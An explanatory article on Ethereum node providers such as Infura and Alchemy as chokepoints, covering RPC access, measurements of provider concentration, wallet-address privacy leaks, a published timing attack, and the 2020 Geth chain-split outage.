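# Node providers as a chokepoint for access to Ethereum and other blockchains

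## How users and applications reach a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain. Each node holds its own copy and checks every addition against the same rules, so no single operator can rewrite the record. A node runs the blockchain's software and exchanges new transactions and blocks (batches of transactions) with other nodes, and anyone can start one without asking permission. Ethereum, in operation since 2015, is the best-known blockchain that also runs programs. People hold its currency, ether, at numbered addresses, and they use smart contracts, which are programs that the blockchain stores and its nodes execute.

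Someone who keeps ether in a phone wallet or trades tokens on a website nearly always depends on a node that belongs to somebody else, usually a company that sells access, known as a node provider. Infura and Alchemy are the best known, and Quicknode, Ankr and Chainstack sell much the same service. These are ordinary businesses, each with a legal address and a government to answer to, and they stand between users and a network whose designers wanted no gatekeeper. A business becomes a chokepoint if enough activity passes through it that its refusal can stop or delay that activity. How far node providers are chokepoints depends first on what they do for users and what they have no power to do.

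### What a node does

An Ethereum node consists of two programs working together. According to *Nodes and clients*, a page of the Ethereum project's public documentation, the consensus client receives blocks from peers and follows the procedure the network uses to agree on the newest one. The execution client runs the transactions in each block and stores the resulting state, which is the balance of every address and the stored data of every smart contract at a given moment.

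Nodes differ in how much they check and how much they keep. A full node checks every new block itself and holds the current state. It discards older states to save disk space, typically keeping only those from the last 128 blocks, or about 25 minutes at Ethereum's rate of one block every twelve seconds. It can rebuild an older state only by processing earlier blocks again. An archive node keeps every past state, so it can directly look up what an address held at block 4,000,000. This takes terabytes of storage, and the usual operators are companies that need the history, such as wallet makers, analytics firms, and websites for looking up old transactions.

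A light client downloads only block headers, the short summaries at the top of each block, and requests all other data from a full node. It can detect false data by checking the responses against the headers, but it has no local copy of the data to use if the full node stops responding.

The operator of any node can also let outsiders use it by opening an endpoint, a web address where the node accepts requests in a format called RPC (remote procedure call). MetaMask, which makes a widely used Ethereum wallet, explains in its help pages that most public blockchains use the same variety, JSON-RPC. The requests are the same whether they go to the user's own computer or to a data centre on another continent. A request can be a read, which asks for information, or a write, which submits a transaction for the network to carry out.

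### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a user has two ether in a MetaMask wallet with the default settings and wants to send half an ether to a friend.

The wallet holds a private key, a secret number that controls the user's address, but the user's balance exists only in the blockchain's state. So when the user opens the wallet, it sends Infura a read request, `eth_getBalance`, containing the address. One of Infura's nodes looks up the address and returns 0x1bc16d674ec80000, which is hexadecimal for two billion billion wei, the smallest unit of ether. The wallet displays this as 2 ETH. The reply includes no proof that the balance is correct, and the wallet displays whatever balance it receives.

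When users request a balance from their own node, it comes from blockchain state that the node has verified, and nobody else learns which address they looked up. Under the default settings, another party does learn the address. MetaMask lists a default feature that requests balances for all of a user's accounts in one batch, which makes the wallet faster but also lets whoever receives the batch infer that the accounts have one owner.

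The user now types in the friend's address and the amount. To build the transaction, the wallet needs two more facts from the provider: how many transactions the user's address has already sent (the nonce, a serial number that stops anyone from replaying an old payment) and the current network fee. A wrong answer here does limited harm. If the nonce is wrong, the network rejects the payment or leaves it waiting. An inflated fee appears on the confirmation screen, though the user may not notice it.

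The wallet then signs the transaction without the provider's involvement. It computes the signature on the user's device from the private key and the full contents of the transaction (recipient, amount, nonce, fee limit), so the key never needs to leave the device. According to Consensys' *Privacy Notice* (2025), the company, which owns both MetaMask and Infura, does not collect private keys. The signature also protects the user, because if anyone changes even one digit of the transaction afterwards, the signature no longer matches the sender and every node that checks it will reject the transaction. A provider therefore cannot redirect the half ether to itself or raise the amount.

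The wallet sends the signed transaction to Infura in a write request, `eth_sendRawTransaction`. The receiving node checks it, adds it to a pool of waiting transactions and passes it to its peers, which pass it to theirs. Any validator (an operator who has deposited ether and takes turns proposing and approving blocks) may then put it into a block. The provider can delay or drop the transaction only before passing it on. Even then, another node will accept the same signed data, because the transaction isn't tied to Infura.

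Finally, the wallet checks whether the payment went through, which is another read, so the user relies on the provider to report the result honestly. A provider could report that a successful payment had failed, and the user might pay twice. But it could not make the payment fail once other nodes had received it. It also could not give the friend a million ether by editing its own copy of the state, because other nodes compute the state themselves and would reject any block built on the edit. Only the provider's customers would see the false balance, and they could discover it was false by checking another source.

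A decentralized application, or dApp, keeps its core logic in smart contracts, but most people use it through an ordinary web page, which often has its own connection to a node provider. *Depermissioning Web3* (Wang and Van Cutsem, 2025) points out that users often cannot change this connection because the developer has built it in. Someone who sets MetaMask to use a private node may still see token prices that the page fetched through Alchemy.

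### API keys

A developer normally connects to a provider with an API key, a code that the provider issues to registered customers. The application includes the key with each request, so the provider can identify the customer, count and bill for requests, and cut the customer off if it chooses. To get a key from Infura, a developer opens an account and confirms an email address, according to MetaMask's *Services documentation*. The free plan includes one key, the next plan five, and team plans as many as the customer wants. Charges begin only above a monthly volume of requests.

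Wang and Van Cutsem compared the sign-up rules of five large providers. Only Ankr offered free endpoints without registration. The other four (Infura, Alchemy, Quicknode and Chainstack) asked for at least an email address. Two of the five accepted payment in cryptocurrency. Wang and Van Cutsem write that, in most cases, registration may mean handing over personal or financial details.

A person can create and use a MetaMask wallet without an email address and, on the default settings, never opens an Infura account. The wallet's maker is in effect Infura's customer. Infura can recognise the user only by the data sent with each request, chiefly the wallet address and the IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. A provider can therefore block a developer by closing their account, but it has to filter requests to block a single wallet user.

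### Why hosting concentrates

Running a node requires paying for a machine with about two terabytes of fast storage and a steady internet connection, and spending time maintaining both. That is hard to justify for someone who makes a few payments a month, and a phone cannot run a full node at all. This explains why people use other people's nodes, but not why those nodes belong to a few companies when thousands of volunteers already run full nodes and could in principle answer the requests.

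Part of the reason is that the Ethereum protocol pays nodes nothing for answering requests, such as a request for an account balance, and does not penalize them for false replies. Validators, by contrast, earn newly issued ether and transaction fees, and they lose part of their deposit for certain kinds of misconduct, such as attesting to an incorrect block. Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro (2023) observe in *Relay Mining* that most of the requests developers make are reads, so most of the traffic earns no protocol reward. A volunteer who opened an endpoint to the public would have to pay for strangers' traffic. Users would also have reason to hesitate to use an anonymous endpoint because it has no reputation to lose, whereas a company that misled its customers would lose business.

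Both papers propose payment schemes to fill the gap. *Relay Mining* was written by people who worked for firms tied to Pocket Network, which pays node operators in its own token, so they had an interest in making the gap look large. Ethereum's rules confirm that the gap exists, but it accounts for less than the two papers suggest. Customers pay companies for node access by subscription, outside the blockchain. The missing reward explains why the service went to businesses that can send invoices, and why those businesses want to know who their customers are, but it does not determine how many such businesses there are.

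Large providers probably also benefit from scale. A provider needs nodes in several regions, spare capacity for sudden demand and engineers on call, and a large one can spread those costs over many customers. It can also afford to offer a free tier that a small rival would struggle to match.

A wallet has to contact an endpoint when it first opens, and its maker chooses the default. Consensys says that MetaMask uses Infura by default and that people have downloaded the wallet more than 100 million times. Users have always been able to enter a different endpoint in the settings, but Wang and Van Cutsem write that most keep the default. They give no count, but the claim is plausible because changing the setting requires knowing what an endpoint is and having another one available. In their survey of 383 applications, nearly half used Infura and nearly a third used Alchemy.

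### Infura, MetaMask and Alchemy

Infura opened in 2016 in the startup incubator of ConsenSys, an Ethereum company founded by Joseph Lubin, one of the blockchain's co-founders. The incubator also produced MetaMask. ConsenSys bought Infura outright in October 2019. At the time, Infura claimed to handle over 13 billion requests a day, according to The Block's *ConsenSys acquires Ethereum infrastructure service provider Infura* (2019). Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro made a best-effort estimate of 7 billion in 2023, based on public material. Neither figure was audited. Infura may have lost traffic, or the figures may count different things.

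ConsenSys later reorganised and put Infura and MetaMask into a single software business. Consensys' *Infura announces plan to foster a decentralized infrastructure ecosystem* credits Infura's Ethereum service with over 430,000 developers. Elsewhere the company markets Infura as the "Internet Service Provider for the decentralized economy", a comparison that critics of concentration could also use.

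MetaMask says it chose Infura as its default node provider because Infura is reliable, has the capacity and respects privacy. Those may be good reasons, but MetaMask's owner also owns Infura, so it had little incentive to consider competing providers carefully.

On 9 September 2026 Consensys (2026), which owns both MetaMask and Infura, announced that it would divide into two companies by the end of the year. The existing company will take the name MetaMask and keep the wallet. A new company will take the name Consensys, along with the Ethereum protocol work and the services for banks. Roberts (2026) reports in *Ethereum giant Consensys spins off flagship MetaMask wallet* that Lubin attributed the split to the consumer business gaining value faster than the rest. The announcement does not mention Infura, but MetaMask's documentation calls it a MetaMask service, and Infura's home page, *Build,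 Scale, Disrupt*, carries the line "Now part of MetaMask Developer". The wallet and its default provider will therefore probably stay together. If they do not, other providers will be able to bid to supply the default endpoint of a very popular wallet.

Alchemy became prominent later than Infura and had no wallet as widely used as MetaMask to send it traffic. It sold to developers, and investors valued it at $10.2 billion by 2022, according to *Consensys Bundles MetaMask and Infura*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Alchemy relies mainly on developers building its API keys into their applications, while Infura has that business and is also MetaMask's default provider.

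### Four ways a provider can affect users

A provider can refuse a request and return an error. It can base the refusal on the API key, the country that the IP address points to, the wallet address, or the smart contract that the request concerns. Consensys states in its privacy notice that it may process IP addresses to avoid serving regions under sanctions, so the means to refuse requests by location are part of normal operation. Users usually notice a refusal because something on the screen stops working.

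A node provider's service can also fail by accident. A software fault or a data centre failure affects every customer who depends on that system, whatever they were doing. The remedy is failover, which automatically switches to another endpoint when the first stops responding. Consensys states that MetaMask may use other providers during an outage. Developers have less protection, as MetaMask's *Build and scale your dapp using services* lists failover to partner companies for customers on its Growth and Custom plans, and only on some networks.

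Misreporting is harder to notice. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (Monperrus, 2025) describes how a compromised endpoint could return false balances, an invented transaction history or a false contract state while the application appeared to work normally. Either the provider or an intruder who controls its endpoint could do this to thousands of applications at once. The provider cannot sign for users, but it can mislead them into signing a trade at a price that does not exist or releasing goods for a payment that never arrived. Monperrus infers this risk from the system's design. The $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025, which he also discusses, came through altered website code, not through a node provider.

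Finally, a provider can observe the requests it handles. Each request carries an IP address, and most carry a wallet address or the name of a contract, so the provider is well placed to link a device to its user's holdings. MetaMask concedes that any provider has the technical means to track users this way, but says Infura does not sell the data. Consensys has also stated that it stores IP and wallet addresses separately. Observation matters because of what others do with the records, since it does not block requests by itself. Consensys's privacy notice allows disclosure to law enforcement where the law requires it.

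### Three tests of a chokepoint

Whether node providers are a chokepoint depends first on how much activity passes through them. Their share will differ according to whether one counts applications, requests or money moved. A trading firm with its own nodes may send transactions worth more than those of ten thousand wallet users, and none of the firm's transactions will appear in Infura's traffic. A provider may also carry an application's reads while the user's wallet sends the writes through someone else.

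A provider must also be able to tell its targets from everyone else. If it cannot, it can refuse access only by shutting off a whole country or a whole service, which mostly affects people it did not mean to stop. An API key identifies a customer well, at least if the registration details are real. A wallet address identifies an account, but its owner can create another for free in seconds. An IP address gives an approximate location, but a virtual private network (VPN) disguises it, and Consensys itself suggests VPNs to users who want to share less. Identifying targets matters when a provider refuses access or gives false data to selected users, but hardly matters for outages, which need no targeting.

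A transaction needs to reach only one willing node, and a provider that rejects it has no control over the others. How hard it is to get around a rejection depends on the user as well as the provider, and the same provider may delay a casual user for a day but a skilled one for a minute. A programmer may need to change only one line in a configuration file. A MetaMask user has to change a setting, and must first know that it exists. If a dApp's developer has built in a single endpoint, its users may have to wait or find another website for the same contracts.

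## Measurements of provider concentration and of what providers can see

The Ethereum protocol does not record who answered a read request, and node providers' published traffic figures are unaudited. Outsiders therefore have to infer how concentrated access is, for instance by opening many applications in a browser and noting which servers each one contacts. Ferreira Torres, Willi and Shinde (2023) did this on a large scale in their privacy study, *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?*, to find out which companies receive users' wallet addresses. Other researchers later used their recordings to count which applications depend on which provider.

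### A crawl of 1,572 applications

Ferreira Torres and his co-authors took 1,998 Ethereum dApps listed on DappRadar, a directory site, of which 1,572 had valid links. A program opened each one in a browser with MetaMask installed, searched the page for a button with a label such as "Connect Wallet", clicked it and approved the connection with a test wallet. It spent at most 30 seconds on each dApp and visited only the landing page. It recorded the outgoing traffic during each visit and searched it for the test wallet's address, including copies that had been encoded or hashed up to three times.

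The program connected its wallet to 616 dApps, or 39%. Many of the other sites were down, used pictures for buttons or required an email login. The researchers also installed 100 wallet extensions by hand and had a script click on ten random elements in each.

The paper gives no date for the crawl, but two of the intercepted identifiers it prints contain timestamps, from 16 January and 3 February 2023. The data is therefore more than three and a half years old.

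Wang and Van Cutsem reused these recordings in their 2025 paper to count how many dApps contacted each node provider. The web pages of 383 dApps sent JSON-RPC requests directly to a provider. Of these dApps, 182 (47.5%) contacted Infura and 119 (31.1%) contacted Alchemy. The exchange Binance followed with 12.0%, then Ankr with 9.4%, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare with 6.8% and Quicknode with 4.2%.

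Because one dApp can use several providers, adding the first two percentages may overstate the companies' combined share. Alchemy and Infura together reached between 182 of the 383 dApps (47.5%), if every dApp that used Alchemy also used Infura, and 301 (78.6%), if none used both. Some dApps must have used more than one provider, because the counts for the six companies above and Chainstack add up to 430, which is 47 more than the number of dApps. But a dApp with two providers may still have no backup, for example if it uses Infura for Ethereum and Binance for the separate blockchain that Binance launched.

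Wang and Van Cutsem's "Traffic Share" column is misleadingly labeled because it counts dApps rather than traffic. A game with ten visitors a day counts as much as a large exchange. The two measures can differ greatly. Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro estimated that in 2023 Ankr handled 8 billion requests a day and Infura 7 billion, although five times as many dApps in the crawl contacted Infura as contacted Ankr.

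The count also leaves out most of the ways requests reach a provider. Of the 1,572 dApps, 1,189 sent no such requests from their pages during the crawl. Some may have fetched nothing in the time allowed. Others probably queried their own servers, which might then have queried Alchemy without the browser showing it. Ferreira Torres and his co-authors found three sites, including the exchange service 1inch, that had switched to their own interfaces for blockchain data since an earlier study. The count also excludes requests made by the wallet itself, such as those sent through MetaMask's default connection to Infura. The 47.5% figure therefore probably understates Infura's reach among wallet users, while its share of requests from trading firms and other automated systems could be much smaller.

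### The claim that two companies carry 70% of requests

Articles about Ethereum often state that Infura and Alchemy together handle about 70% of its RPC requests. HackerNoon's *When Amazon Crashed, "Decentralized" Blockchain went Down With it* repeats the figure without a source and relies on a contributor to Lava Network, which competes with both companies, for its commentary. *The RPC Infrastructure Crisis Nobody Talks About*, a post by Mike on the forum of BlockEden, a smaller node provider, divides the 70% into 42% for Infura and 28% for Alchemy. It assigns 4% to BlockEden and 3% to people who host their own nodes, also without a source. The 3% figure is a reason to distrust the others, because outsiders can't count the requests people send to their own nodes.

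Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, gives different figures. On one page it says that over 60% of requests go through three companies, and on another that over 80% go through fewer than five. These figures could both be true, but they are unlikely to come from one measurement.

An early version of the claim was about Infura alone. At a developers' event in San Francisco in February 2018, a speaker said that Infura processed 6 billion queries a day. A former Google employee who wrote up the event in HackerNoon's *11000:1 Ethereum Query to Transaction Ratio! What’s going on?* guessed that this was 70–90% of all Ethereum queries. The writer derived a total of 6.7 billion from the 90% guess, so the total is not evidence for the share, and acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the total. The writer also guessed that Infura handled only 10–20% of transactions. If both guesses were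 roughly right, one company could handle most reads while most writes went elsewhere.

Alchemy has advertised that it powers about 70% of the largest Ethereum dApps. In August 2022 the research firm Messari estimated that 65% of Ethereum nodes were in data centres and that three companies hosted 69% of those, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Someone may have restated the 70% or the 69% figure as a share of requests, but this is a guess.

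None of the sources that repeat the claim explains how anyone counted the requests, though the claim could still be roughly right. Olshansky and Rodríguez Colmeiro come closest to testing it. They estimate daily requests for Infura, Ankr and Pocket Network (1.5 billion), but put question marks in place of Alchemy's number. If those four were the entire market, Alchemy would have needed about 15 billion requests a day, twice Infura's volume, for the two companies to reach 70% together. It would have needed even more if there were other providers.

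A third company, PublicNode, also handles a large volume of traffic. In June 2026, a counter on *RPC Endpoints*, the home page of its free endpoint service, showed 6.1 billion requests in 24 hours, including 1.76 billion for Ethereum. Given that volume, Infura and Alchemy would have to handle at least 4.1 billion Ethereum requests a day between them to have a 70% share. Companies of their size might well do that, but PublicNode's counter isn't enough to determine their share.

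### Where the nodes are

Messari counted machines, and there is a known method for such counts. Software joins Ethereum's peer-to-peer network, collects the IP addresses of the nodes it finds, and looks up which hosting company owns each address. Chainstack, a node provider, did this in September 2019 and found 8,933 nodes. Abrosimova (2019) reports that 61.6% of them were on cloud servers and that a quarter of all the nodes were on Amazon Web Services.

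Amazon's share is higher in most later counts. HackerNoon's article on the Amazon outage of October 2025 reports that Amazon hosted 2,371 of 6,408 nodes, or 37%. But the share depends heavily on which nodes a survey includes. In one public crawler's data, Amazon hosted 33% of 3,348 nodes when nodes that had fallen behind the chain were included, and 18% of 2,397 when they were left out. The German company Hetzner hosted more nodes than Amazon in the second count. The two counts may come from different days, so leaving out the nodes that had fallen behind may not explain the whole difference.

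The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a newer survey, Neumueller's *Ethereum After the Merge*, in July 2026. It maps where nodes are and what hardware they run on to estimate the network's electricity use. About 31% of node activity is in the United States and 39% in the European Union, with nodes clustered at Hetzner, Amazon and the French company OVH, according to The Block's summary, *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026). Neumueller told The Block that nobody knows exactly how many validators run behind any one node. The distribution is different when counted by validator. Four Pillars, a research firm, attributes 6.5% of validators to Hetzner, 5.1% to OVH, and more than 10% to three American home internet companies.

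A cloud company's share of nodes is weak evidence of a node provider's share of requests. Surveys count each node once, whether it serves millions of people or only its owner, and they may miss nodes that a provider keeps behind its own network equipment. Cloud companies and node providers can also disrupt access in different ways. Infura can block one wallet address while serving others. Amazon can shut down a customer's servers, or have an outage that stops them, but it would normally leave the customer to filter individual RPC requests.

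According to HackerNoon, Infura, Alchemy and Quicknode all run large clusters at Amazon. If so, an application that switches between them may still depend on the same data centres, and Amazon's share of RPC requests could be well above its share of nodes.

### Which requests carry a wallet address

A provider with a large share of traffic has power over particular people only if it can tell them apart. Ferreira Torres and colleagues found that 211 of the 616 dApps that accepted the test wallet sent its address to at least one outside company, and they counted 137 recipients in all. Infura ranked first, receiving the address from 42 dApps. Alchemy ranked second, with 39 through one of its web domains and 16 through another. Three quarters of the 20 most common recipients supplied blockchain data, and the rest were tracking and analytics companies such as Google Analytics.

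The researchers also tested 66 sites for decentralized finance (trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts) that Winter and colleagues had examined earlier. The earlier study had found 13 sites that passed the wallet address to a total of 14 third parties. The new crawl found 39 sites and 64 third parties. Some sites had changed in the meantime, but most of the difference arose because the two studies used different methods. Winter and colleagues looked only at requests that carry their data in the web address. RPC requests normally carry it in the message body, so the earlier study missed most of the traffic to node providers.

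Ferreira Torres and colleagues call all these transfers leaks, whether the recipient is an advertiser or a node provider. But an application cannot look up a balance without telling somebody the address, and the researchers accept that such transfers are unavoidable. A browser extension that blocks trackers can cut off an analytics company with little harm to the user, but if it blocked the node provider, the application would have no data to display.

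Of the 100 wallet extensions, 13 sent the user's address to third parties, of which there were 24 in total. MetaMask is not among the 13, even though it sends its users' addresses to Infura by default. This may be because the count covers only transfers to outside companies, and MetaMask and Infura have the same owner. Whatever the reason, the wallet count understates how many users a node provider can recognise.

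When a request contains a wallet address, the provider can block that address without blocking other users. But many requests don't contain one. For example, a dApp may fetch token prices before a visitor connects a wallet, so the provider sees only an IP address and the name of a contract. This is probably one reason why 182 dApps contacted Infura but only 42 sent it the test address, although the crawler's failure to connect to most sites explains part of the gap.

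Blocking a blockchain address works better in combination with the IP address, since the owner can always make a new blockchain address. Ferreira Torres and colleagues read the privacy policies of the 20 most common recipients and found that all except Pocket Network stated that they collect IP addresses. If a user abandons a blocked account and opens another from the same home connection, such a provider can link the two. A provider that serves many dApps can also follow one user from site to site, which no single dApp can do.

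Winter and colleagues proposed a defence in which the wallet shows each dApp a different invented address and substitutes the real one without the dApp seeing it. Ferreira Torres and colleagues object that the dApp would still receive the user's true balance. Ethereum records balances to the last wei, so few active accounts hold exactly the same amount, and anyone can search the public state for the matching account.

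### Identifying users by timing

Someone without access to a provider's records may also be able to link an IP address to a wallet. *Time Tells All* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed for an observer of internet traffic, such as an internet service provider or a government with access to border routers. Encryption hides the contents of the messages, but the observer can still see each message's timing, size, and source and destination IP addresses. When a connection opens, the observer also sees the name of the server, such as one of Infura's.

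The attack exploits the way a wallet checks on a transaction. After MetaMask submits a transaction, it requests the latest block number from Infura every 20 seconds. Whenever the number has risen, it checks whether the transaction has gone through. Infura's reply to this check is tiny until a block includes the transaction, after which Infura returns a receipt of more than a thousand bytes. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect that receipt from the size, direction and spacing of ten consecutive packets, with 99.74% accuracy.

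The receipt shows roughly when the payment entered the blockchain. With a block every 12 seconds, a check every 20 seconds and 0.4 seconds of network delay, the payment should be in one of the two latest blocks (20.4 ÷ 12, rounded up). The researchers searched three to be safe, and these contained the right transaction in 99.69% of cases. An average block held about 153 transactions in their August 2024 data, so one observation reduces the possible addresses from millions to at most about 460.

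The observer then waits for another payment from the same IP address, draws up a second list of senders and keeps only the addresses that appear on both. A third payment shortens the list again. The true sender is on every list, while a stranger who makes a payment once a week is very unlikely to be. Exchanges and trading bots appear repeatedly, so the researchers discard every address with a 1% or greater chance of appearing in any given three blocks, or about one transaction an hour. Only 0.03% of addresses are that active. Discarding them reduces how often false candidates survive three rounds from 97.66% to 1.47%.

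The expected success rate after *m* payments is

P = α^m × (1 − R)

where α is the probability of recognising each receipt and R is the probability that a false candidate survives. With α at 0.99, three payments and R at 0.0147, P is 0.970 × 0.985, or about 95.6%.

To test this, Wang and colleagues set up 90 simulated users in Sydney, Zurich and Nanjing who copied the payment patterns of ordinary Ethereum accounts. The users' traffic passed through routers the researchers placed on cloud servers along realistic routes to Infura. Over two weeks in March and April 2025, the users sent 1,099 transactions on an Ethereum test network, and the researchers also attacked 100 transactions on the real network. After three payments, the method identified the single correct address in 96.80% of cases on the test network and 95.33% on the real one. It did about as well with two other Ethereum wallets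 and on test networks for Bitcoin and Solana.

These rates assume that the observer sees three payments and that all of them come from one user at one IP address. A phone that moves between networks may change its IP address before the observer has seen three payments. In an office where many people share one public IP address, the lists may have no sender in common, and the attack fails. The researchers consider it an open problem to apply the attack to users behind a VPN or Tor, a network that relays traffic through several volunteers' computers. For very active users, the method produced about 17 candidates on average instead of one. The experiment used the researchers' own devices and routers, so it doesn't show how often a real internet company would capture enough payments.

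A government could use the attack to learn which wallet belongs to a particular broadband customer without Infura's help. It could then require providers to refuse that wallet's address. The provider doesn't need the statistics, because MetaMask's request for a receipt names the transaction and arrives with the user's IP address. Users who run their own nodes at home send no such requests over the internet, but they are open to an older kind of attack, in which an observer connects to nearly every node and watches which one broadcasts a transaction first.

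### The dispute over Infura's privacy policy

In 2022 Infura updated its privacy policy to say that it would collect users' IP addresses and wallet addresses. Soon afterwards, Ferreira Torres and colleagues reported that the update had caused concern among Ethereum users. They objected that Infura, as MetaMask's default provider, could link the wallets and IP addresses of millions of people, many of whom had never chosen it and might not know it was involved.

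The policy described something that had always been technically possible, but it was still unclear what Infura kept and for how long. Any provider can refuse a request as it comes in, but only one that has kept the user's IP and wallet addresses can later tell an investigator who used a particular wallet.

Consensys continued to collect IP addresses after the dispute, and its 2025 privacy notice still allows this. The company says it stores them separately from wallet addresses. Separate storage makes casual lookups harder, but if both sets of records include exact times, anyone who holds both could match them much as Wang and colleagues matched packets to blocks. This would take less guesswork, since a server log can record the time of a request far more precisely than a window of three blocks.

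## What the outages of 2020 and 2025 showed

Infura's Ethereum service failed for about six and a half hours on 11 November 2020, and on 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon interrupted it for nearly ten. For the first few hours, an outage affects customers much as a refusal of service would, so the two outages give some idea of how much depends on one company. The 2020 fault was in node software that anyone might have been running, while the 2025 fault was in a group of data centres that Infura shared with many other businesses.

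### The bug in Geth

About 80% of Ethereum nodes ran a program called Geth in August 2020, according to *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing* by Yang, Kim and Chun. At the time, a node ran one program instead of today's two, and miners, who competed using computing power, produced the blocks that validators produce today.

Ethereum gives smart contracts a built-in function for copying data. If a contract copies the value 0x32 from its working memory and then overwrites the original with 0xf9, the copy should still be 0x32. Geth versions 1.9.7 to 1.9.16 stored only the location of the original instead of a separate copy, so the "copy" also changed to 0xf9. If the contract then saved that value permanently, these versions computed a different blockchain state from all other Ethereum software. Such a difference makes a node reject the block and every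 later block built on it.

Sources disagree about how long the bug existed. CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum’s Infura-iating Outage Revives Decentralization Concerns* quotes Péter Szilágyi, a lead developer of Geth, as saying it was dormant for "2+ years". A CoinDesk article reproduced by Cryptonewz (2020) dates the fix to early October 2020. *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, which Szilágyi published under his user name, karalabe (2020), gives dates that contradict both. Version 1.9.7 introduced the bug on 7 November 2019. Yang reported it on 15 July 2020, and five days later the team released a one-line fix in version 1.9.17 without telling users what it was for. The bug was therefore eight months old when the team fixed it, and just over a year old when somebody triggered it on the live network.

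### The morning of 11 November 2020

The triggering transaction entered the blockchain in block 11234873. Nikita Zhavoronkov, lead developer of the block explorer Blockchair (a website for looking up transactions), put the time at 07:08 UTC (CoinDesk, 2020). The transaction came from Optimism, a project building a faster network on top of Ethereum. CoinDesk reported that a representative of Optimism later wrote that the project had set off the bug on purpose, apparently as a test. Zhavoronkov did not think it was malicious.

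Nodes running the old versions rejected the block. Some miners also ran those versions and kept extending a separate chain. About 30 of their blocks were worthless once the split ended, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020). Yang and his co-authors put the value transferred in those blocks at about $8.6 million, based on the ether that moved in the same-numbered blocks of the surviving chain. The figure is a rough estimate of traffic on the abandoned chain, not a measure of losses. *Ethereum Chain split November 2020* (2020), a post on the forum of the security company OpenZeppelin, explains that one transaction could enter both chains. Many of the payments on the abandoned chain therefore probably also went through on the main one.

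Infura posted its first notice at 08:12, about an hour after the split. At 09:03 it reported adding capacity, and at 09:47 it announced that it had found the cause. It gave the details at 11:23 in its incident log, *ETH1 Mainnet API service degradation* (2020). The company had kept several components on older, affected versions of Geth, including 1.9.9 and 1.9.13. Components on 1.9.19 or later still worked, so Infura had been running software from both sides of the split.

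The repair took nearly five hours after Infura identified the cause. Corda's *An analysis of Ethereum’s recent chain split* (2020), by an engineer on a rival platform who drew on Infura's full report, explains some of the delay. Applications that got no answer kept repeating their requests, which overloaded services that were still healthy, and Infura had to shut those down as well. Infura had also modified its copy of Geth, which made the new version harder to install. At 12:37 the company began turning away holders of "core accounts" to reduce the load while it worked. It let them back in by 13:12, then restored requests for old blockchain states, and declared the incident over at 14:42.

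### What stopped and what kept working

CoinDesk named MetaMask, Uniswap (a token exchange), the lending services MakerDAO and Compound, and the wallet MyCrypto among the applications that went down with Infura. But Compound told The Block that the outage had not affected it (*Ethereum's consensus bug chain split revives the specter of network centralization*, 2020), so Infura's customer list does not reliably show which applications failed. The smart contracts behind these services kept running, and anyone with a working node could still use them, but many people could reach them only through a web page or wallet that depended on Infura.

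Binance stopped withdrawals of ether and Ethereum-based tokens. Some accounts state that it stopped trading, but its chief executive's message that morning, reproduced in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum accidentally “hard forks” after Infura outage* (2020), mentions only withdrawals. The pause lasted about an hour, according to Cryptonary's *Major outage on Ethereum's infrastructure provider* (2020). *Ethereum Infrastructure Provider Infura Suffers Temporary Outage* (Adams, 2020) reported that other exchanges, including Bithumb, also had trouble and that price feeds for ether were delayed.

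A few hours offline could also put deposits at risk. Matt Luongo's company Thesis built the Keep Network, whose participants deposited ether and could lose part of it if they failed to carry out certain duties on time. Luongo told CoinDesk that participants risked this penalty during the outage because they could not reach the main chain. Ether's price still rose 4.6% that day.

Most of the network kept working. Chainstack's nodes stayed up, and CoinMarketCap reported that the providers Alchemy and BlockCypher appeared unaffected. Whether a dApp worked that morning depended largely on which provider its developer used.

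### Old software and shared dependence

After the outage, the common advice was to run one's own node. Paolo Ardoino, chief technology officer of the exchange Bitfinex, which ran its own, argued that every exchange should. This would have helped only if the node was up to date, since a private node on version 1.9.13 would have failed at the same block as Infura's. Blockchair had decided that the July release was a minor change and not worth the downtime, so it ended up on the abandoned chain, as Infura did. Chainstack, which rents out nodes as Infura does, kept its customers at most two versions behind the newest. It reported afterwards that its dedicated nodes were all on 1.9.21 or later and had no trouble. Chainstack was advertising itself, but its claim fits what Geth and Infura reported about the versions.

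Owning the node would have made more difference to the recovery. Blockchair had already repaired its service by upgrading Geth when CoinDesk published its first report, while Infura was still down. Infura's customers could not upgrade its nodes, so they could only wait or move to another provider. The flood of repeated requests also resulted from sharing nodes, since a private node that stops answering receives repeated requests only from its owner's applications.

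By deciding when to upgrade, Infura in effect decided for all its customers. The Block's research arm had estimated that spring that Infura supported as much as 70% of Ethereum dApps. If those dApps had run their own nodes, some would also have upgraded late and failed. Szilágyi reported that most nodes on the network had upgraded by November, so probably fewer than half of the dApps would have gone down, and each would have recovered at its own pace. This assumes that businesses upgrade about as promptly as other node operators, which they may not. Infura had slowed its own upgrades after new releases caused trouble, according to CoinMarketCap. Chainstack's report describes the same caution as normal in banking.

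A different software fault could have stopped both private and hosted nodes. On 12 November, the day after the split, the Geth team released an urgent fix for a flaw in Go, the programming language Geth is written in. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash every Geth node, and with them a major part of the network. Having a node that runs another program, such as Nethermind or Besu, helps against this kind of fault. The Ethereum Foundation's notice recommended looking into these alternatives, and Infura promised to add other programs to its own systems.

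### The argument about silent repairs

Nobody had told Infura that version 1.9.17 was important, and Szilágyi defended this silence in his report. He wrote that node operators take weeks or months to install even a scheduled upgrade, so announcing a serious bug gives an attacker time to exploit it before they finish. A large internet company can repair all its own machines before the public hears of a flaw, but the Geth team has no control over other people's nodes. The team judged that an accidental trigger was very unlikely and that a deliberate attack after an announcement was much more likely. Szilágyi considered the result a success because the network as a whole had survived, and he treated the problems of projects that relied on Infura as secondary.

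He based his estimate of the chance of an accident partly on the bug having lain dormant for over a year. When the team decided in July to keep quiet about the bug, it had been there for eight months. That is still a long time without an accident, but the report makes the July decision look somewhat safer than it was.

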